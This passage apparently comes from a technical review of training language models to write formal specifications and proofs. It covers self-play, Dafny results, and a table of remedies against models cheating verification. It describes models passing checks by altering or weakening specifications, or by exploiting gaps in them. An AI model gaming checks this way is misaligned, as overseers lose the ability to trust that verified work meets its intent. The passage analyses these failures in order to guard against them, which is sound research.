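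The difficulty labels give some protection against bad specifications. A trivial specification soon counts as easy, so it won't serve as an example for writing hard ones. A contradictory postcondition counts as impossible, and no program for it can enter the training data. But a specification can be hard to prove and still omit something important. The proposer also doesn't have to capture any user's intention, so self-play trains a model to satisfy specifications, not to write faithful ones.

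### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the specification in advance | A specification for every exercise, plus a cheap check that the model hasn't changed it | The specification is weak, and the model finds the gap |
| Reward agreement with a hidden reference | A reference for every exercise, plus extra proofs for every attempt | The reference is wrong, or the solver misses a proof |
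| Add negative tests | Generating wrong outputs once per exercise, then running each specification on them | The tests miss a weakness, or the specification can't run |
| Use a critic | One or more model calls per specification | The critic accepts weak specifications |

For training in proof writing, keeping the specification fixed is the best starting point, because it removes the easiest way to cheat with little extra effort. A critic can then filter out bad exercises before training begins. Making the critic part of the reward is riskier because model judges miss some wrong specifications, as described earlier, and reinforcement learning would reward a model for writing more of the wrong specifications that the judges accept.

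Training a model to write specifications requires a signal of how strong they are, and negative tests look like the most practical one. Reference specifications are expensive if experts write them, and *Re:Form* avoided that expense only by using ones Claude wrote. *SpecRL* can build its tests automatically, but it has to leave out methods whose specifications can't run, and its tests inherit any bugs in the code. Correct outputs from contests or from users, as in Ye and colleagues' data, avoid the inherited bugs. Whichever signal a team uses, it should evaluate the trained model on wrong outputs that weren't used in the reward.

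It is unclear whether the gains in specification writing would carry over to real systems, because the tests so far use short or synthetic programs. In *Re:Form*, Dafny accepted about 84% of the best 14B model's specifications for programs like those in its training data, but only 14.0% for synthetic programs that chain several functions. Imitation alone reached 8.3% on the chained programs, so the training beyond imitation did help. Real systems also have long-lived data, outside services and unwritten requirements, so someone has to decide which outputs are wrong before writing a negative test.
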